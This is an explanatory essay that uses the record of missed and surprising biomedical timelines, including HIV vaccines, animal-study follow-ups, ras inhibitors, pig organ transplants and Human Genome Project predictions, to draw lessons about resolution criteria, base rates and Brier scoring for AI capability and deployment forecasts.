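# Lessons for AI forecasting from the failed timelines of biomedical breakthroughs

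## Timeline forecasts, how they are scored, and how a treatment reaches patients

A timeline forecast is a statement that something will happen by a certain date. For decades, scientists, officials and companies have made such forecasts about vaccines, cures, gene therapies and longer lives. Many of the advances did not arrive by the forecast date, and some came sooner than almost anyone expected. People who forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar task with a shorter record, and the medical record is one place to look for mistakes they might repeat.

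On 23 April 1984, Margaret Heckler, the US Secretary of Health and Human Services, told a press conference that government scientists had found the probable cause of AIDS, the virus now called HIV. According to the text of her statement (McGinnis, 1984), she hoped to have a blood test widely available within about six months and a vaccine "ready for testing in about two years".

The blood test came late. TIME magazine dates the first approval to 2 March 1985, a little over ten months after the announcement. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States, first allowed human testing of a candidate vaccine on 18 August 1987, almost sixteen months past Heckler's date, according to its *HIV/AIDS Historical Time Line 1981-1990*. As of December 2026 there is still no HIV vaccine. *An Empirical Approach to HIV Vaccine Development*, from the US institute for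 infectious diseases (NIAID), lists only one large trial that found any protection. That trial, RV144, followed more than 16,000 adults in Thailand for three and a half years and found 31% fewer infections among the vaccinated. Gray (2026) writes that the next trial of whether a vaccine works is "likely five or more years away".

The official made her forecasts for the two products on the same day, based on the same discovery. One was off by a few months, while the other, as most people understood it, was off by decades. What causes such errors in medicine, and which of those causes also affect forecasts about AI?

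### Forecasts, targets and promises

Strictly speaking, a forecast states what will happen by a date, ideally with a probability. A target is a result that an institution sets out to reach by a date, whether or not it expects to. Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos make much the same distinction in *Forecasting, planning and goals*, a chapter of their OTexts textbook, where they describe goals as "what you would like to have happen". They add that organisations too often set goals without forecasting whether they are realistic. Much public talk about cures is a loose promise rather than a forecast or a target. It attaches a date to a hope but gives no probability and no plan that anyone could hold the speaker to.

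Heckler's "we hope" sits somewhere between a target and a promise. The government's own information sheet of the same day, *Background on AIDS Virus* (1984), dropped that phrase and said a vaccine "should be ready for clinical testing" within two years. When the news reached New Zealand, NZPA-Reuter's *Researchers claim A.I.D.S. breakthrough* reported researchers as saying that a vaccine "might be developed within two years". The two-year timeline stayed the same, but the predicted event changed from the start of testing to a finished vaccine. According to MIT Technology Review, its columnist Judith Randal doubted the date at the time.

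Whether Heckler was wrong depends on the resolution criterion, the rule, fixed in advance, that decides whether a forecast came true. She gave none. "Ready for testing" might mean a vial of vaccine in a freezer, an experiment on chimpanzees or a trial in people that a regulator has approved. According to IAVI (2021), a non-profit that develops AIDS vaccines, a researcher named Zagury ran an unofficial trial in Zaire before the American one, without regulatory approval or preclinical testing. If that trial counts, the forecast missed by less. It probably shouldn't count, but nobody had ruled it out in advance.

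"A cure in ten years" is ambiguous in three ways. The word "cure" could mean that patients never need treatment again, or only that most of them stay well while taking a drug. The patients covered could be everyone with the disease, people with one rare form of it, or a single volunteer. People tend to forget the third ambiguity, which is how widely the treatment must be used. Lenacapavir, a drug that gives strong protection against HIV infection with two injections a year, shows why this matters. *攻坚40余年，HIV疫苗研发终见曙光* (Zhang, 2026), a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, cites United Nations figures showing that a little over 50,000 people in nine countries of sub-Saharan Africa had used the drug by the end of June 2026, while about 1.2 million people worldwide caught HIV in 2025. A forecast that such an injection would exist by 2026 would have been correct, but a forecast that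 it would have stopped the epidemic by then would have been badly wrong.

A version that someone could score might be that, by 31 December 2036, the FDA will have approved a treatment for this disease after which at least half of the trial participants went five years with no detectable disease and no further drugs. Because of the five-year follow-up, participants must receive the treatment by the end of 2031, or earlier to give the regulator time to review the results. That leaves less than five years for research, although the original forecast seemed to allow ten.

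Researchers who score forecasts have to decide exactly what counts as each outcome. In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022) asked the leaders of clinical trials to estimate the probabilities of outcomes in their own trials. A trial counted as on time only if it closed on or before the date in its first public registration, and as fully recruited only if it enrolled at least the registered number of participants. A trial that stopped early because the treatment worked counted as a success, and one that stopped because it had no realistic chance of success counted as a failure.

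### Base rates and reference classes

A forecaster can look at how similar projects have gone before asking what is special about this one. Those past projects are the reference class, and the base rate is how often a given outcome occurred among them. Benjamin and colleagues estimated a base rate for punctuality from 7,327 trials registered between 2013 and 2017, and found that 27.3% had finished on time. That figure is probably too high, because it includes only trials with a recorded finishing date by December 2019 and leaves out late ones that were still running.

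Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, turns the idea into a procedure for large construction projects. The planner picks a reference class broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison, works out the spread of outcomes in it, and places the new project within that spread. Flyvbjerg calls this the outside view. In the inside view, planners reason from the details of their own project. His example comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who once worked with a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members guessed that they would need 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had done. He admitted that about 40% had given up and that he could think of none that had finished in under seven years. He had known this when he gave his own optimistic guess. The team carried on and finished eight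 years later.

The tendency to underestimate how long one's own project will take is called the planning fallacy. The outside view is a good defence against it, but its weak point is the choice of reference class. Flyvbjerg concedes that precedents are harder to find for unfamiliar technologies, and that history may fail to predict outcomes outside all precedent, which is a problem for anyone forecasting the first vaccine against a new virus. Zhang recounts that early HIV vaccine researchers tried to repeat the success of the hepatitis B vaccine by using synthetic copies of a protein from the virus's outer envelope. But HIV mutates so fast that antibodies against one strain often do nothing against another. The reference class of vaccines against viruses included successes, but the narrower class of vaccines against viruses that mutate this quickly would have been far less encouraging, and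 perhaps too small for statistics. To choose the narrower class, a forecaster would also have had to know that the speed of mutation mattered.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events an 80% chance, about 80% of them happen. One miss at 80% therefore proves very little, since about a fifth of such forecasts should miss. Checking calibration requires many forecasts and, when they look ten or twenty years ahead, a long wait for the outcomes.

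The usual measure of accuracy comes from weather forecasting. Glenn Brier, of the US Weather Bureau, worried that forecasters would learn to play whatever system graded them and stop reporting what they believed. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score that removes the temptation. In its common modern form, for events that either happen or don't, it is the average squared gap between the stated probability *f* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

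Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (*f* − *o*)²

A Brier score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier's original formula also counted the gap for the event not happening, so his scores run from 0 to 2.) If a forecaster gives an 80% chance that regulators will approve a drug by 2030, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if they do not approve it by then and (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if they do. A colleague who said 50% scores 0.5² = 0.25 either way.

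Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Someone who always says 80% scores better than someone who always says 50% only if the events happen more than 65% of the time. Squaring also rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. If the true chance of an event is *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the expected score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is smallest when *q* equals *p*.

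A score of 0.25 takes no knowledge to reach. The base rate sets a tougher standard. In Brier's worked example, it rained on three occasions out of ten, and a forecaster who couldn't tell wet periods from dry ones would do best to say 30% every time, for a score of 0.21 on the modern scale. The ten forecasts in the example scored about 0.10, so whoever made them knew something beyond the average. By the same arithmetic, anyone who gives every clinical trial a 27.3% chance of finishing on time can expect a score of about 0.20, if the base rate holds. Those forecasts would be well calibrated but wouldn't help anyone pick out which trials will be late.

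Heckler's forecast can't be scored this way, because she gave no probability and nobody can now say which one she had in mind. If the event did not happen in time, her score would be 0.64 if she meant 80% and 0.25 if she meant 50%.

### From the laboratory to the patient

Predicted dates for new treatments also go wrong because the route to patients is long and most of it comes after the discovery that makes the news. Researchers first study the treatment in the laboratory and in animals. In the United States, a developer must then apply to the FDA for permission to test it in people, submitting animal toxicity data, manufacturing details and a plan for the trials.

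Human trials normally run in three phases, and *Step 3*, the FDA's guide to clinical research, gives the usual size and length of each. *Developing New Drugs & Medical Devices*, a guide for patients from SecondsCount, reports the FDA's goals for reviewing the results. After a medicine is approved, patients who rely on a public health system may still have to wait for that system to agree to pay for it. *Patients in Europe waiting longer for new medicines as inequality grows* (2026), from the European industry federation EFPIA, measures that delay across 36 countries.

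| Stage | Purpose | People | Typical duration | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Find a tolerable dose and the acute side effects | 20 to 100 | Several months | FDA |
| Phase 2 | Early evidence of benefit, more on safety | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | FDA |
| Phase 3 | Show whether the treatment helps, find rarer side effects | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | FDA |
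| Regulatory review | Decide on approval | – | Goal of 10 months, or 6 for priority drugs | SecondsCount |
| Payment and availability in Europe | Reach patients after approval | – | Median 532 days | EFPIA |

Adding up the longest trial phases gives less than seven years, but IQVIA (2026), a company that runs trials for drug makers, reports a median of 10 years for clinical development in 2025. Part of the difference is time between trials. The IQVIA Institute, the company's research arm, put these gaps at 17 months of a typical programme in 2024, down from 32 months in 2022, and IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that they have since grown by three months. Finding participants is also slow. Brian O'Dwyer, an IQVIA executive, writes in Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026) that enrolment took 16.3 months in 2025,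 up from 14.9 the year before. He gives total development times of 9.7 years for 2023 and 8.9 for 2024, so the return to 10 reversed a recent improvement. ITIF (2024), a Washington think tank, gives a range of 11 to 16 years from the first patent filing or the first human subject to launch. Most drugs that enter phase 1 never reach the market.

These figures are typical, and they can be much worse for a particular disease. RV144 needed over five times as many people as the largest ordinary phase 3 trial, because a prevention trial has to wait for some of its healthy volunteers to become infected. Zhang notes that lenacapavir has made the next HIV vaccine trial harder still, because researchers will struggle to see what the vaccine adds if many participants take a drug that already prevents infection. Gray's proposed design is a first test of the principle, and a licence would require a separate,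 later trial. If the first trial begins in 2031 or later and lasts about as long as RV144, a licensed vaccine looks unlikely before the second half of the 2030s, even if everything works.

The last stage, from approval to availability, varies most by country. EFPIA's median of 532 days covers 168 medicines that won European approval between 2021 and 2024, and the wait ranges from 56 days in Germany to 1,201 in Romania. On average, 49% of the medicines were not available to patients. EFPIA represents companies that want faster and more generous payment, so its proposed remedies deserve more caution than its count of days.

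### Capability and deployment forecasts in AI

AI developers and outside testers mostly use benchmarks to measure what a system can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The tasks might be mathematics problems with known solutions, or faults in real software that count as repaired when the program passes certain tests. The score is usually the share of tasks the system gets right. A capability forecast predicts what an AI system will be able to do, usually in such a test. For example, it might predict that some system will score 90% on a named benchmark by a named date. Such a forecast is fairly easy to resolve if the forecaster also specifies how many attempts the system gets, which tools it may use and how to treat answers that have leaked into its training data. A deployment forecast predicts how widely people will use a technology, or what it will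 change. A capability forecast is closer to a forecast of a trial result, while a deployment forecast is closer to a forecast of how many patients a drug will reach.

Clinical trials illustrate the difference between capability and deployment forecasts. O'Dwyer writes that AI could help companies keep up momentum between trial phases. A capability forecast might be that by 2028 an AI system will draft trial plans that expert reviewers rate as highly as those of experienced staff. A deployment forecast might be that by 2030 the gaps between trials will take up less than 12 months of a typical programme. The first forecast could come true and the second still fail if companies take as long as they do now to decide whether to go ahead with the next trial.

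## What became of announced medical breakthroughs

Heckler's missed vaccine forecast is weak evidence about medical promises in general, because it is a single case and the virus may have been unusually difficult. To learn how often such promises come true, several researchers have traced what happened to batches of old announcements.

### Tracing old promises

In *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*, Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis (2003) identified 101 papers in six major science journals, published from 1979 to 1983, whose authors clearly promised a new way to treat or prevent disease. By October 2002, 27 of the 101 technologies had reached a published randomised trial, and 19 had a favourable result in at least one. Five were licensed, and only one of those was in extensive use.

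Technologies that reached patients tended to advance early. One with no published human study after 10 to 12 years was unlikely ever to get one. When the original paper had an industry author, human testing came about eight times as fast. Ioannidis (2004), in *Materializing research promises*, takes this to mean that companies develop research they were involved in from the start and rarely adopt other people's. But companies may also join projects that already look close to a product, and the figures don't show which explanation is right.

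Dan Hackam and Donald Redelmeier tracked 76 animal studies, each with more than 500 citations, published in seven leading journals between 1980 and 2000. *Bias During the Evaluation of Animal Studies?* (Knight, 2012) reports that by May 2006, randomised trials in people had confirmed 28 of the results and contradicted 14. The other 34 had not reached such a trial. *Clinical impact of high-profile animal-based research reported in the UK national press* (Bailey and Balls, 2020) reports that eight of the 76 led to approved therapies.

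Bailey and Balls searched the British national press of 1995 for reports of animal research that promised a specific medical benefit, and found 27 breakthroughs after merging repeated stories. Twenty-five years later, they counted one success, 20 failures, three partial successes and three inconclusive cases. (Their item-by-item list instead adds up to 21 failures, four partial successes and one inconclusive case.) The success was a paste that surgeons inject into broken bones, which carries warnings about infection and leakage.

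Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024) made a newer and broader count in *Analysis of animal-to-human translation*. They gathered 367 therapies from 122 published reviews and separately analyzed the 281 whose first animal study was more than ten years old.

| Follow-up | Sample | Reached a randomised trial | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues | 101 papers, 1979–1983 | 27% | 5% |
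| Hackam and Redelmeier | 76 animal studies, 1980–2000 | 55% | 11% |
| Bailey and Balls | 27 newspaper breakthroughs, 1995 | – | 4% clear success, 11% partial |
| Ineichen and colleagues | 281 therapies tested in animals | 40% | 5% |

If a reader in 1983 had given each of the 101 papers a 50% chance of producing a licensed treatment within about twenty years, their Brier score would have been 0.25. They could have scored about 0.05 by giving every paper a 5% chance, without understanding any of the science.

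### Problems with the counts

None of these samples represents research as a whole, because Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Hackam, Bailey and their colleagues all chose work that looked promising or had attracted attention. Such work might do better than average because editors and other scientists singled it out, or worse because striking results attract attention and are more likely to be flukes. In *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings*, Ioannidis (2006) gives the example of a 1994 *Nature* cover story that announced a gene for osteoporosis, which supposedly explained 75% of the inherited variation in bone density. A study about 100 times as large later found no link. Still, earlier announced breakthroughs are the natural reference class for judging the next one.

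The newspaper study calls for more caution. Bailey works for Cruelty Free International, which campaigns against animal testing, and he and Balls asked whether animal experiments had proved useful, not whether forecasts had come true. Galantamine, an Alzheimer's drug extracted from daffodils, was already in phase 3 trials when newspapers wrote about it in 1995, and four European countries licensed it in 2000. A forecast of approval within five years would have been right. Bailey and Balls counted the drug as only a partial success because its benefits are in doubt and its development had not depended on the rat experiments the newspapers had reported.

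They also found exaggeration in every article they examined. This seems harsh, because one of the six articles on leptin, a hormone that made fat mice thin, had the story right within days. It ran in *The Independent* under the headline "Diet Hormone Makes Mice Thin, but Not Humans".

Knight is a critic of animal research too. Ineichen and colleagues conclude that animal results carry over to people more often than critics assert, and they put the agreement between positive results in animals and in people at 86%. They still find an approval rate of 5%, so opposition to animal research probably doesn't explain the low figure. The two numbers are compatible because a favourable early trial often doesn't lead to approval, and half of the therapies were never tested in people. Their sample is also skewed, since 166 of the 281 therapies were for diseases of the circulation, including stroke,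 and only 1% of those won approval. Without them the rate would be roughly 10%.

The hardest problem is deciding how long to wait before counting a treatment as failed. Bailey and Balls classed a treatment as failed if no regulator had approved it by the time they wrote. Some of Hackam and Redelmeier's studies were followed for only about six years. Leenaars and colleagues, who reviewed such follow-ups in *Animal to human translation* (2019), warn that even ten years may be too short. Ineichen and colleagues found a median of ten years from the first animal study to approval, and the slowest therapy took 34 years. That median covers only the 5% of therapies that were approved, so a forecaster who applies it to a new result in mice ignores the other 95%.

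### Five breakthroughs of 1995

Several of the supposed failures have moved since 2020.

In March 1995 *The Times* reported on drugs to inhibit *ras*, a family of genes whose mutations drive many tumours. Bailey and Balls summarised the promise as a possible cure for many cancers and found that the drugs had failed in human trials. In May 2021, seven months after they published, the FDA approved sotorasib, which blocks one mutant form of a Ras protein, for some lung cancers. In August 2026 the FDA announced the approval of daraxonrasib, a Ras inhibitor, for the most common form of pancreatic cancer (FDA, 2026). Patients on the drug in the main trial lived for a median of 13.2 months, against 6.7 months for those on chemotherapy (OncLive, *FDA Approves Daraxonrasib for Metastatic Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma*, 2026). Developers are now turning to earlier treatment and other tumours (Wahner,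 *Daraxonrasib's Expanding Reach Signals a New Phase of RAS Inhibition*, 2026).

Ras proteins were the right target, and the drugs came 26 to 31 years after the headline, but the chemistry had to change. Drug companies in the 1990s mostly tried to block an enzyme that helps attach Ras proteins to the cell membrane, whereas the newer drugs bind to the proteins themselves. The six and a half extra months are valuable, but they are not a cure.

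*The Times* reported on DNA vaccines in June 1995. A DNA vaccine delivers a piece of genetic code that the patient's own cells use to make a fragment of the germ, which trains the immune system. Twenty-six years later, in August 2021, India authorised one, ZyCoV-D, against COVID-19, a disease nobody knew of in 1995. By then, closely related vaccines that carry the instructions in RNA instead of DNA were already in mass use.

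In 1995, newspapers described two kinds of injection for obesity, one based on antibodies against fat and the other on leptin. Neither became a treatment for ordinary obesity, but injections that imitate a gut hormone called GLP-1 later did. The FDA approved liraglutide, a daily injection for weight loss, in December 2014, and semaglutide, a stronger weekly one, in 2021. Their success surprised most of the field. The *Daily Mail* had told readers in July 1995 that a daily jab might soon be enough. That forecast came true for injections after 19 years but was false for leptin, and Bailey and Balls, who were tracking leptin, scored it as a failure.

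Pig organ transplants are the most instructive case because the people involved gave dates. Imutran, a British company, had put hearts from genetically modified pigs into ten monkeys, which survived for an average of 40 days. The director of transplant services at Papworth Hospital planned to begin human trials in 1996 and thought the organs were at least five years from general availability. Imutran had dealt with hyperacute rejection, the immune attack that can destroy a foreign organ within minutes. When critics raised the slower forms of rejection, its medical director replied that these had not appeared in the time frame of the experiments. The slower forms did appear later, and when researchers removed the pig sugar that provokes the first attack, they found that antibodies also attacked other pig molecules. By 2018 researchers had tried between 26 and 30 different genetic modifications.

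Bailey and Balls wrote in 2020 that human trials still seemed distant. In January 2022, surgeons at the University of Maryland transplanted a heart from a pig with ten genetic changes into a man, who lived for about two months. In March 2024, surgeons in Boston gave a living patient a pig kidney. The idea was the same as in 1995, but the first patient came 26 years late. These were single operations on very ill people, whereas the newspapers had written about an end to the organ shortage.

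The inherited deafness item is harder to classify. In March 1995 *The Guardian* reported that a mouse gene had pointed researchers to a cause of combined deafness and blindness in children. Twenty-five years later Bailey and Balls found no approved therapy connected with the finding. A gene therapy for inherited deafness, Otarmeni, is now approved. A Wisconsin hospital announced in August that it was the first in the United States to give it outside a trial, according to WMPL's *Children's Wisconsin delivers first FDA-approved gene therapy for genetic hearing loss* (2026). But Otarmeni treats children with faults in the OTOF gene, which cause deafness without other symptoms, so it doesn't treat the combined deafness and blindness reported in 1995.

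Gene therapy for OTOF deafness can work well. A Shanghai team treated the second ear of four children whose first ear had already responded to a similar therapy. Before treatment, the second ear responded only to sounds above 95 decibels. Six months after treatment, the threshold had fallen to between 43 and 80 decibels, according to 虎嗅网's *AAV基因疗法重复给药治疗OTOF相关耳聋的临床研究发表* (2026). The general hope of 1995, that finding a deafness gene would lead to a treatment, came true for a different gene and different children.

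### Wrong date or wrong direction

A forecast has the wrong date if the promised method eventually works, but later than promised, as with pig hearts and DNA vaccines. It has the wrong direction if the promised method never works, even if another method achieves the same goal. Leptin for ordinary obesity is one example. Another is marimastat, a pill that *The Independent* reported in May 1995 might control cancer, but that later failed in human trials.

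If forecasters tend to get dates wrong, they should add years. If they tend to get directions wrong, they should lower the probability that the thing will happen at all, because extra years won't help much. Bailey and Balls's rule doesn't distinguish between these two errors. By their criteria, *ras* inhibitors would no longer count as a failure, and DNA vaccines might now count as a partial success, a label Bailey and Balls allowed for treatments in restricted use. Most of the 27 promises would still be unmet.

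In a 2004 commentary, Ioannidis suggested that claims in basic science had often been premature. Biologists of the 1980s and 1990s studied one or a few chemical pathways at a time, while most common diseases involve dozens or hundreds of genes. Many people instead blamed the poor record on translation, the work of turning a discovery into a treatment, which would mean that the discoveries were sound and the treatments were merely late. If Ioannidis is right, many of the 96 promises that had not led to a licensed treatment were mistaken from the start, and faster translation would only have revealed the mistakes sooner.

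It is hard to tell a late breakthrough from a failed one while waiting. In 2005 a *ras* inhibitor and marimastat would have looked much alike, as cancer drugs that had disappointed in trials. The best argument for persisting with *ras* was that so many human tumours carry mutations in it, which remained true after one kind of drug failed. A gap of 10 to 12 years without a human study is a useful warning sign, because technologies rarely recover from one, but pig hearts took more than twice that long after the monkey experiments. Without a deadline, a believer can call any failure late, so forecasts need a resolution criterion that names both the method and the date.

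A forecast that names a method is riskier than one that names only the result, because it depends on that one method working. Another item from 1995 was a malaria vaccine grown in edible plants. The World Health Organization recommended a malaria vaccine for wide use in 2021, but its manufacturer makes it in yeast.

### A forecast for 2008

In February and March 1988, Mike Darwin and Steve Harris published a two-part article in *Cryonics*, a magazine for people who hope to have their bodies frozen for future revival. "The Future of Medicine" described what doctors would be able to do by 2008, a broader subject than the single results that newspaper stories mostly cover. Darwin, who had worked in clinical medicine for most of a decade, warned readers that regulation would slow everything down.

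A reviewer of the article 24 years later judged its predictions right about medical costs, somewhat right about diagnosis and fairly wrong about almost everything else. Darwin found the exercise depressing. He also admitted that, while writing the article, he had thought almost none of it would happen within twenty years but felt he had to come up with something, so the published dates were earlier than he expected.

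Some of the forecasts were accurate. Darwin and Harris expected abdominal surgery to shift towards thin instruments and cameras passed through small openings, and within a few years surgeons were routinely removing gallbladders that way.

The article also predicted a wave of drugs designed to fit the enzymes of bacteria and viruses. This forecast was half right, though Darwin later called it wrong and the reviewer agreed. They had good reason in the case of bacteria, since companies had largely stopped developing new antibiotics, but their verdict is too severe for viruses. Chemists designed the HIV protease inhibitors to block an enzyme of the virus, much as the article had described, and the first of these drugs reached patients in 1995. By 2006 Ioannidis was writing of a "revolution now apparent in HIV therapeutics".

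Darwin and Harris thought organ transplants from animals would be increasingly common by the mid to late 1990s, with apes as the first successful donors and pigs later. Like Imutran, they got the date wrong. They were also wrong about apes, because surgeons turned to pigs instead.

For gene therapy they forecast "very gradual application", which was about right, but they were wrong about which diseases would come first. They expected it to begin with storage diseases, in which a missing enzyme lets waste build up in cells, and to reach cancer in 2000 or later. China approved a gene therapy for cancer in 2003, while European regulators did not approve one for a storage disease until 2020. Sanfilippo syndrome type A, another storage disease, got its first approved treatment of any kind in September 2026, according to The Biotech Times' *Ultragenyx wins FDA approval for FAYUVI in Sanfilippo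 syndrome Type A* (2026).

Darwin thought his predictions were worst in his own specialty, saving the brain after the heart stops. The article predicted that doctors would abandon chest compressions and instead open the chest and massage the heart directly. It also suggested that bystanders might learn to leave the patient alone, but they are still taught to press on the chest. Darwin and Harris also expected drugs that would protect the brain when blood flow returned. In 1999 Darwin and his colleagues announced that dogs had recovered fully after more than 16 minutes without a heartbeat, but 13 years later he knew of no such drug on sale.

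He blamed the regulatory system. Cost and caution may well explain why so many treatments of this kind never reached a proper trial, but they are a weaker explanation for what happened to those that did. Of the 166 therapies for circulatory disease that Ineichen and colleagues counted, 29% reached a randomised trial and 1% won approval. One review in their collection, on cardiac arrest, suggests a simpler problem with timing. Researchers typically gave animals the drug about nine and a half minutes after the heart stopped, while patients in the human studies got it after about nineteen.

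## From finding a gene to treating a disease

Most readers cared about the deafness gene in the news in 1995 because it might lead to a treatment. People who find the cause of a disease often think they have done most of the work of treating it. That belief shaped the forecasts around the Human Genome Project, the international effort from 1990 to 2003 to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA. Its leaders predicted what doctors would do with the results and by when, and many of those dates have passed.

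### The promises of June 2000

On 26 June 2000 President Bill Clinton announced the first draft of the human genome alongside Francis Collins, who led the public project, and Craig Venter, whose company Celera had sequenced the genome by a different method. The White House's *Remarks by the President, Prime Minister Tony Blair of England* (2000) records Clinton saying that "in coming years" doctors would increasingly be able to cure Alzheimer's, Parkinson's, diabetes and cancer "by attacking their genetic roots". Venter spoke of "at least the potential" to bring cancer deaths down to zero "during our lifetimes". More than 600,000 Americans still die of cancer each year, but nobody can score either statement, because Clinton gave no date and Venter spoke only of a potential.

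At the press briefing afterwards, a reporter asked when the big breakthroughs might start. Collins said that within ten years people would be able to learn their genetic risks for common illnesses such as diabetes and heart disease, and that in perhaps 15 or 20 years there would be "a complete transformation in therapeutic medicine" (The White House, *White House Press Briefing*, 2000). Venter was more careful this time, warning that the diseases people care about most could take longer because researchers would first have to understand how all the genes work together.

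Collins also described his own search for the cystic fibrosis gene in the 1980s, which had taken about ten years and perhaps 100 investigators. With the new database, he said, one junior researcher could do it in a couple of weeks. His comparison was a fair account of how much faster finding a gene had become, but it did not cover how long the later steps would take.

### Scoring the lists for 2010 and 2020

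Collins showed the slides of his forecasts again in a talk to science writers, *Perspectives on the Human Genome Project* (2010). The table compares the forecasts for 2010 and 2020 with what happened, and the verdicts are based on the wording on the slides.

| Due | Forecast | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Predictive genetic tests for a dozen conditions | Tests existed, though they said little about most common diseases | Right |
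| 2010 | Ways to reduce the risk for several of these | Extra screening or preventive surgery for inherited breast and colon cancer | Right, but partly true in 2000 |
| 2010 | Many primary-care providers begin to practise genetic medicine | Ten years later doctors still reported trouble interpreting genetic results | Mostly wrong |
| 2010 | Genetic testing of embryos widely available, its limits fiercely debated | Fertility clinics in many countries offered it, amid debate | Right |
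| 2010 | Reasonably effective US law against genetic discrimination | A 2008 law covers health insurance and jobs, but not life insurance | Right |
| 2010 | Access still unequal | It was | Right |
| 2020 | Gene-based "designer drugs" for diabetes, hypertension and other diseases coming on the market | A few, notably for high cholesterol | Mostly wrong |
| 2020 | Cancer therapy precisely targeted to the tumour's molecular fingerprint | Routine for some cancers | Partly right |
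| 2020 | Genetic tests standard practice in prescribing many drugs | Rare outside a few hospitals | Mostly wrong |
| 2020 | Diagnosis of mental illness transformed, new therapies under study | Psychiatrists still diagnosed from symptoms, while new therapies were in trials | Main part wrong |
| 2020 | Laboratory methods suggest that altering genes in eggs, sperm or embryos could be safe | An international commission concluded in 2020 that no method was reliable enough | Wrong |

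Collins judged his own forecasts more favorably. In *Has the revolution arrived?* (2010), he wrote that all six of his forecasts for 2010 had come true, "with some caveats", but admitted that the project had not yet directly affected most people's health care. In *Promises, promises, and precision medicine* (2019), Joyner and Paneth concluded that forecasts he had made around the same time as those six had failed.

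Joyner and Paneth were scoring a different text, a lecture published in 1999 in which Collins imagined a patient of 2010 whose doctor offers him a set of genetic risk tests. *The efficacy of predicting gene prediction* (2010) discusses this scene. In the Center for Genetics and Society's *Precision medicine's rosy predictions haven't come true*, Joyner and Paneth explain that they took the lecture to mean that such tests would change how people at risk behave and transform medical care by 2010. The slides mostly required only that something be available, which was easier to achieve. In *Implications of the Genome Project for Medical Science*, an article from the same period, Collins, McKusick and Jegalian noted that doctors could already test for inherited risks of breast and colon cancer.

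The forecasts for 2020 were harder to meet, since most describe what doctors would do or what patients could buy. GEN, a biotechnology magazine, asked specialists to judge some of them twenty years on. Jesse Salk, an oncologist who also runs a sequencing company, thought the cancer forecast was better than Collins had probably realised, because doctors now routinely use mutations to choose drugs for lung, breast and bowel tumours. But Collins, McKusick and Jegalian had thought it likely that by 2020 every tumour would have its own fingerprint and individually targeted therapy. Mary Relling, a pharmacist whose hospital tests patients' genes before prescribing, told GEN that few other hospitals do. Many clinicians don't know how to act on the results, and insurers often don't pay for the tests.

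Some forecasts from the same people were much too cautious. Collins expected the cost of sequencing one person's genome to fall below $1,000 by 2030, and Illumina claimed to have reached that price in 2014. In *Fast Forward to 2020* (2000), an article in the US government newsletter Human Genome News, Daniel Drell and Anne Adamson expected scientists to have perhaps 1,000 complete genomes of all species by 2020. Public databases held hundreds of thousands by then. But they also forecast that the number of drugs would grow from about 500 to at least 3,000, and that gene therapy would make several hundred diseases curable. The FDA approved a little over 600 new drugs from 2001 to 2020, about a quarter of the 2,500 the forecast required. GEN counted two approved gene therapies in the United States.

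These forecasters underestimated how fast people would learn to read DNA and overestimated how fast that knowledge would lead to treatments. The project's success may have misled them. Collins told Congress in *The Future of Genomics* (2003) that the project had met its goals more than two years early and $400 million under budget. But engineers can test a new sequencing machine in days and build a better one, while a drug developer may wait years to learn that a drug doesn't work.

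The predicted date of the therapeutic revolution also moved. In 2000 Collins put it 15 or 20 years away. In 2010 he said in HealthDay's *Human genome turns 10* that most of it lay "in the next 10 to 20 years", and in *A genome story* he gave himself one or two decades "or however long it takes". *Precision Medicine in 2030* (Denny and Collins, 2021) then set out a new list of hopes. Part of the original vision has arrived, but late. PHG Foundation's *Genomics, medicine and population health to 2050* (2026) describes genomics as part of mainstream care for cancer, rare diseases and infections in many countries. Healthy people, who were the main focus of the forecasts for 2010, have gained much less.

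Collins's later predictions are not yet due. He expected that by 2030 genome-based health care would be the norm and a full computer model of a human cell would exist, and that by 2040 gene therapies or gene-based drugs would be available for most diseases.

### Why knowing the gene was not enough

In June 2000 Clinton gave one good example, leukaemia patients in trials of a drug that targeted the faulty gene. The drug was almost certainly imatinib, which the FDA approved the following May. It turned chronic myeloid leukaemia from a fatal illness into one that most patients live with for decades. The disease is about as well suited to drug treatment as a genetic disease can be, because a single fused gene causes it, the gene makes an overactive enzyme with a pocket that a small molecule can block, and a pill easily reaches blood cells. Even so, the approval came four decades after researchers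 first saw the abnormal chromosome in 1960.

Common diseases rarely have one genetic cause. Collins, McKusick and Jegalian wrote that researchers expected five to ten genes, perhaps more, to be involved in diabetes. By 2024 geneticists had linked more than 600 regions of the genome to type 2 diabetes alone. They used genome-wide association studies, which compare the DNA of many people with and without a disease, and most of the variants they found have small effects. If a variant raised a person's lifetime risk from 10% to 12%, a doctor would still give that person the same advice about diet and exercise as anyone else. Combining many variants improves prediction, but by 2010 the known ones explained only a small fraction of inherited risk, which is why Collins conceded that meaningful prediction was still quite limited.

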